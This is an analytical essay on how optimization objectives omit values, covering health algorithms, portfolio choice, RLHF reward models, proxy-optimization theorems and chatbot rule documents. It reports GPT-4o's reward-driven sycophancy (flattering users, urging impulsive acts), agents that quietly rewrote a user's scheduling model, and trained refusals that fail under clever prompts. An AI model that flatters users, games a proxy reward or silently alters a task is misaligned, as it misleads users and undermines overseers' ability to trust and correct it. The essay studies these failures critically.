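This ignores the conversations that people have at the cooler, which spread ideas and build trust. Nokhiz and colleagues therefore add a term for every pair of employees. It subtracts a benefit B if the two share a slot and adds a cost C if they do not:

> minimize L₁(n₁) + … + L_k(n_k) + (sum of C over pairs in different slots) − (sum of B over pairs in the same slot)

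They give no numbers, so suppose there are four employees and two slots, with room for all four in each. Let the delay cost of a slot be n², and let B and C be the same for every pair. The totals are:

| People in each slot | Original objective | With B = C = 0.9 | With B = C = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 10.6 | 9.4 |

The original objective splits the group evenly. With weights of 0.9 in the new term, the even split is still best. With weights of 1.1, it is best for everyone to go together. The decision depends on how much a conversation is worth, which somebody has to choose.

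Nokhiz and colleagues call their first four steps descriptive and only the last two normative, but choosing B and C belongs to the fourth step and is a value judgement. Deciding what B measures is also a value judgement. They include employees among the neglected parties, but then ask which conversations improve productivity and define the benefit as one to the company, so an employee's enjoyment of time with colleagues still counts for nothing. The formula also differs from their explanation. They describe the cost of an interaction as the time it takes away from work, but C applies only to pairs who do not meet.

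Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum acknowledge that the weights depend on context and that their method does not resolve conflicts of values. For example, they ask how to weigh an hour's delay in building a road against a household's displacement. The method is still useful as a checklist because it requires the modeller to list the people affected before solving anything. Their other two cases concern an AI hiring tool and a sales campaign. All three are constructed examples rather than field tests, so there is no evidence yet that organizations make better decisions by following the method's six steps.

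### Measuring the wrong thing

Hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose which patients get extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one that scored patients by the likely cost of their care. American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Someone who is very ill but rarely sees a doctor can therefore get a low score, even if the cost forecast is exactly right.

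The researchers used the algorithm's scores and medical records for patients at a large hospital to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The researchers then simulated a correction in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it, until the health gap at the cut-off closed. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity rather than the performance of a new algorithm, because the simulation relied on each patient's recorded health.

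Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict, by training new models on the same data. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

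If a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, predicting cost instead of health is a technical error, and a better label corrects much of it. An insurer that mainly wants to save money might keep the cost label on purpose, which would be a value problem. Choosing a health label also takes judgement, because a count of conditions gives mild and severe illness the same weight, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most from extra help.

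Measurement can also fail without favouring any group. In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose investments that give the best expected return for a given risk. An investor has to estimate those returns from past data, and the method tends to put too much money into assets whose returns the investor overestimates. Laufer and colleagues quote the finance scholar Philippe Jorion, who wrote that optimization "systematically overweights the assets with the highest estimation errors".

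An investor might be choosing among ten unrelated funds that all have a true average return of 5% a year and a typical yearly swing of 20 percentage points. After ten years of data, the estimate of each fund's average return is typically off by about 6.3 points, and the highest of the ten estimates will be about 14.7% on average. If the investor buys only the fund with the highest estimate, they will expect about 14.7% a year, but the true average is still 5%. Dividing the money equally among the ten funds also gives an average of 5%, but cuts the typical yearly swing from 20 points to 6.3. Markowitz's method takes account of risk, so it would not usually put everything into one fund, but it also tends to put too much money into funds whose returns have been overestimated.

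DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio optimization methods with equal weighting on seven sets of financial data. None was consistently better than equal weighting. They estimated that with 25 assets, an investor would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, for Markowitz's basic method to beat equal weighting. Relying on that method with too little data is a technical error, since investors who lose money this way are failing at their own goal.

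Richard Michaud, who criticized Markowitz's method in the 1980s, thought that many firms avoided portfolio optimizers mainly because managers did not want to give up decision-making power to quantitative analysts. Even if the managers were being selfish, their clients may not have lost much as a result.

### Solving an easier problem

A relaxation, the easier problem that an analyst solves in place of a hard one, can promise more than anyone can deliver. Suppose a council has a budget of 10 and can fund two projects, each of which costs 6 and returns 6. It can't build part of a project. The true problem is to

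> maximize 6x₁ + 6x₂
>
> subject to 6x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 10, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1

Both projects would cost 12, so the council can afford only one and the best possible return is 6. If the analyst allows x₁ and x₂ to be any numbers between 0 and 1, the problem becomes easier to solve. The council could then fund one project fully and two-thirds of the other, for a return of 10.

The relaxation is useful as long as the analyst explains it. It proves that no plan can return more than 10, and rounding the fraction down happens to give the best real plan. An analyst who reports 10 as the optimal return has promised the council 4 more than any real plan can return. In a larger problem, nobody may notice the error until the council has spent the money.

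A quick rule that lacks the guarantee of an approximation algorithm can do very badly. Suppose the council could choose instead between a small project that costs 1 and returns 2, and a large one that costs 10 and returns 10. If the analyst funds projects in order of return per unit of cost, the small one comes first and leaves too little for the large one. The council gets 2 when it could have had 10. The analyst can prevent this by comparing the rule's answer with the best single affordable project and choosing whichever returns more. For problems of this kind, that always achieves at least half of the best possible return, and here it achieves all 10.

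Laufer and colleagues direct this criticism mainly at companies that develop products in a hurry, since researchers usually state their guarantees. An analyst who relaxes a problem carelessly makes a technical error, but one who hides the relaxation to make a plan look better is dishonest and wrongs the people who rely on the plan, even if it works out.

If the two projects in the council's original problem are clinics in different towns, either clinic returns 6, and a computer that solves the problem exactly may pick whichever one the analyst listed first. The equations give no reason to prefer either town, so the council still has to decide which one should get the clinic.

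## What does the argument imply for the objectives given to AI systems?

Laufer and colleagues discuss machine learning only briefly. Training a model means searching for the parameters with the smallest loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. They point out that whoever defines the loss sets priorities, and that organizations often turn predictions into decisions without considering the social effects or feedback loops. They also mention an advertiser who targets social media ads to maximize engagement, which may not be best for society.

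Gilbert went further in other work. In 2022 Gilbert and several colleagues proposed "Reward Reports", documents that the developers of a deployed learning system keep updating to record what it optimizes for, why they chose that goal and how the system changes after release. In 2023 Gilbert and many others, led by Stephen Casper, surveyed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. They concluded that some of the method's problems cannot be solved within the method itself, including that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

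### Training on human feedback

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, divides the method into three phases. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. People then rank the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings and give any answer a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. The last phase usually includes a penalty for changing the model too much, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike the answers that people ranked. The optimization problem is then to

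> maximize (average reward score) − β × (drift from the original model)

The decision variables are the model's parameters. Drift measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and the developer chooses the weight β.

The reward score is a proxy for the quality of an answer. It reflects the judgement of the people the developer hired or whose clicks the developer collected. It leaves out effects on anyone outside the conversation, later effects, and faults that a rater can't see, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case.

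A single score also hides disagreement. Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, and 60% of the votes go to A. Under the standard formula, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, or every rater chooses A 60% of the time. Nor does the gap show why raters chose A. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that people may prefer an answer because it is truer, more cautious, politer or just shorter.

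The weight β then determines what happens to the minority's choice. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the optimal odds of A to B after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β:

| β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

An engineer could set β to 0.1 for purely technical reasons and nearly eliminate the answer that four in ten people preferred.

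### Two cases from OpenAI

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, and the weights on these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

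Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combination caused trouble, as with the transit authority's tolls and carpool lanes. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the update, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

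OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a technical error by the company's own standards. A company that cared only about approval would have had no reason to withdraw it. In its first account, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Giving more weight to long-term feedback would not settle whose preferences should count, and OpenAI concedes in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

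OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the different signals, so its account of the thumbs ratings' role is a best guess. The decision to release is better documented, because the company described the conflicting evidence it had and which evidence it followed. It has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials go well, which makes good behaviour a constraint on release, in the terms of the 2023 paper.

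OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

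The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks one reason is that it reused model-written answers as training data, so each generation of models learned the habit from the last. This feedback loop resembles the one in predictive policing. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

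Mentions of goblins are harmless, and few people would say they involve a neglected value, but the case is useful because the unwanted behaviour was easy to count. OpenAI could search for a word, compare scores with and without it, and find the reward responsible. Flattery is harder to detect because no single word marks it, and users who enjoy it are unlikely to report it.

### When does leaving out a value do harm?

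Every objective leaves something out, and usually this isn't disastrous. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a theorem in 2020 about what happens to the omitted values. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth restates the theorem and examines when the result is harmful.

The model describes the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. True value depends on all of these features, but the proxy includes only some of them. Raising any feature uses more of a limited budget. The theorem is that if optimization settles on a feasible state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state.

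If an omitted feature is still above its minimum, the proxy is not yet at its maximum. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some of the budget, and using that budget to increase a feature the proxy does count raises the proxy.

In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limits are 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total value of 6.64. Maximizing x pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25. One possible path from a starting point of (3, 3) is:

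| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the optimizer uses spare budget, and true value rises. Once that budget is used up, it can raise x only by lowering y, and the last quarter-point increase in x lowers y by two points. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

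From (2, 2), the same optimization raises true value from 4 to 4.25. This example is the basis of Neth's first objection to the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict harm. Their condition, compactness, says that the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimum levels are ignored. Roughly, gains in some features cannot make up for endless losses in another. Under this condition, they prove that optimizing a proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. But a feature's minimum level may prevent that. In the example, y cannot fall below zero, and someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off.

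Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. If the lowest possible score is −100, the set of feasible states scoring at least −100 includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Yet proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 while keeping all states in the same order. Compactness no longer holds, but maximizing x from (3, 3) still makes things worse.

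Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", any feasible state with the highest true value keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would. Actual Balance holds if today's state is (3, 3), because no state with y at zero is worth more than 4.25. It fails if today's state is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

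A modeller can ask the same question about a real omission, namely whether we would be worse off than now if the omitted value fell as low as it can go, no matter how well we did on everything in the objective. If that value is honesty in a chatbot that gives medical advice, we surely would be.

The theorem describes the end result of optimization but doesn't estimate how soon harm begins. It also assumes that values compete for the same limited resources. Agreeableness and candour compete when a user is wrong, since an answer can't both endorse a claim and correct it, but a clear answer need not be less accurate. In practice, the drift penalty also stops training before the reward score reaches its maximum. Neth favours a similar remedy, which is to optimize the proxy, stop if things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This depends on someone noticing the decline, and in April 2025 OpenAI's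 trial results wrongly suggested an improvement.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this concern to AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that a fixed objective that scores only outcomes tends to produce catastrophe once the system is capable enough. A system that acts at random is usually harmless because it lacks the competence to do much damage. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as stopping at (3.58, 3) would in Neth's example. They assume that the system knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective. They also assume that a world optimized for an arbitrary goal would be nearly worthless to us. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept the mathematics without expecting the catastrophe.

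### Limits and considerations in the companies' rules

Companies that train chatbots also publish documents on how the chatbots should behave, and these make the choice between a constraint and an objective explicit. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* mostly describes factors for its model, Claude, to weigh in reaching an overall judgement, but it also names some things Claude should never do. Anthropic says it relies mainly on judgement because rules may not cover every situation.

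OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained in March 2026 that a request for help making a bomb should meet a hard safety boundary. A user who asks for a humorous insult should generally get one, even though the default rules discourage abuse. Such a default differs from a weight in an objective because setting it aside depends on who has the authority to do so. No amount of benefit to the user relaxes a root-level rule.

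Publishing a limit lets outsiders check it, which is the advantage that Ramirez and colleagues saw in constraints. But in training, a published limit may become just one weighted signal among several. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals take into account agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers, among other things. Other signals can outweigh a rule against flattery, and in GPT-4o they apparently did. The published rules therefore show how the company wants its models to behave, but their actual behavior depends more directly on the reward signals and their weights, which the company does not publish in full.

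### Who chooses when an AI system builds the model?

AI systems can also formulate optimization problems for other people. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin tested agents that build and solve a model while talking to a decision-maker about start times for ten schools. The decision-makers were 436 parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators, all played by language models. Each had private preferences about one school's start time, how many students start at once and disruption to current schedules. Some spoke vaguely and others precisely.

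The best of four agent designs found a schedule that fully satisfied the simulated person in 65% of conversations. When it had to answer after one message, it succeeded 17% of the time, or 26% if the person tried to state every preference at the start. The simulated people often realized what they wanted only when they saw a proposal that lacked it.

With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, an ordinary chatbot set-up without special instructions or tools succeeded in 31% of conversations. With the newer GPT-5, the ordinary set-up reached 45% and the best design 63%, so the advantage of careful design was already shrinking.

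Agents that wrote their own code sometimes changed the problem in ways the user didn't understand. One agent suggested leaving some schools without a start time to show how tight the schedule was. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the model so that one school no longer needed a start time. The best design prevented this by giving the agent only four tools, which let it fix or forbid a start time, change an objective's weight, cap an objective, or remove a constraint.

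These tools make the model more reliable but leave most value choices with the researchers. A parent can ask for less disruption but can't change how the model measures it. The formula averages the change in start time over schools, so a school with 100 pupils counts as much as one with 1,000. It also treats moving a school earlier as no worse than moving it later by the same amount. A parent who worries about tired teenagers can protect one school by fixing its start time, but can't add sleep as a goal for the district.

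The measure of success is also narrow, because each conversation serves one person. A schedule scores perfectly if it satisfies a parent at one school, even if families at the other nine schools would object. Drossman and colleagues leave conversations among several stakeholders to future research. Since language models played all the decision-makers, the study shows only that conversation helps an agent find preferences somebody has already defined. Real people may be less consistent, and an agent may influence what they want.

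### Can an optimizing system respond to norms at all?

Sarma goes much further than Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, claiming that no system built on optimization can be governed by norms, however well people choose its objective. A system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Training on human feedback turns all values into one score, so the system will trade away any value for enough of another. If accuracy counts for 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

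Sarma anticipates several replies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only gives refusal a high weight, which is why cleverly worded prompts can overcome it. An external filter can block a list of outputs, but then the filter enforces the boundary instead of the model. Methods with several objectives still require choosing one compromise, and that choice implies an exchange rate between the objectives.

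That conclusion is too general. If satisfaction can never add more than 10 points to the score and accuracy is worth 100, no gain in satisfaction can make up for losing accuracy, so a single score can protect accuracy absolutely. A constraint has the same effect without any limit on satisfaction, just as the city developer had to build the 25th affordable flat however much profit it could make by leaving it out. Sarma would answer that such a system merely follows a rule, whereas a norm also has to guide behaviour in cases nobody listed. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how well a system generalizes rather than whether it optimizes.

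Sarma's argument also requires the trained model itself to be a maximizer. Developers use optimization to find the model's parameters, but the finished model produces text by sampling from probabilities, and its training doesn't determine what mechanisms it contains. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever reproduced best, yet it produced people who sometimes refuse to break a promise whatever they are offered. Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the required mechanism but never that it has it, which makes the claim hard to test on any system, including a person.

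The failures Sarma cites are still real, and trained refusals do fail under pressure. Sarma advises that qualified people independently check every consequential output, with enough time to do so thoroughly. This is sensible whether or not the impossibility claim is true.

Zhou and colleagues keep optimization but give up the single fixed objective. They think one score is justified when the goals are measurable, stable across situations, comparable with each other and can legitimately be traded off, as when a program has to pass a set of tests. In other cases, they want a system to estimate several qualities of each action, such as truthfulness, privacy risk and reversibility. A separate rule then determines which of these qualities matter in the situation, which are constraints and whose interests count. The actions the system compares include stopping to ask a question, refusing, and passing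 the matter to a human.

This answers part of Sarma's complaint, since other benefits can no longer offset a breach of privacy once the rule treats privacy as a constraint. It also makes a great deal depend on applying the rule correctly. The same request for a person's address may come from a friend sending a parcel or from a stalker. If the system mistakes the stalker for a friend, it won't apply the privacy constraint, and the person who lives at the address can't object because they aren't part of the conversation.
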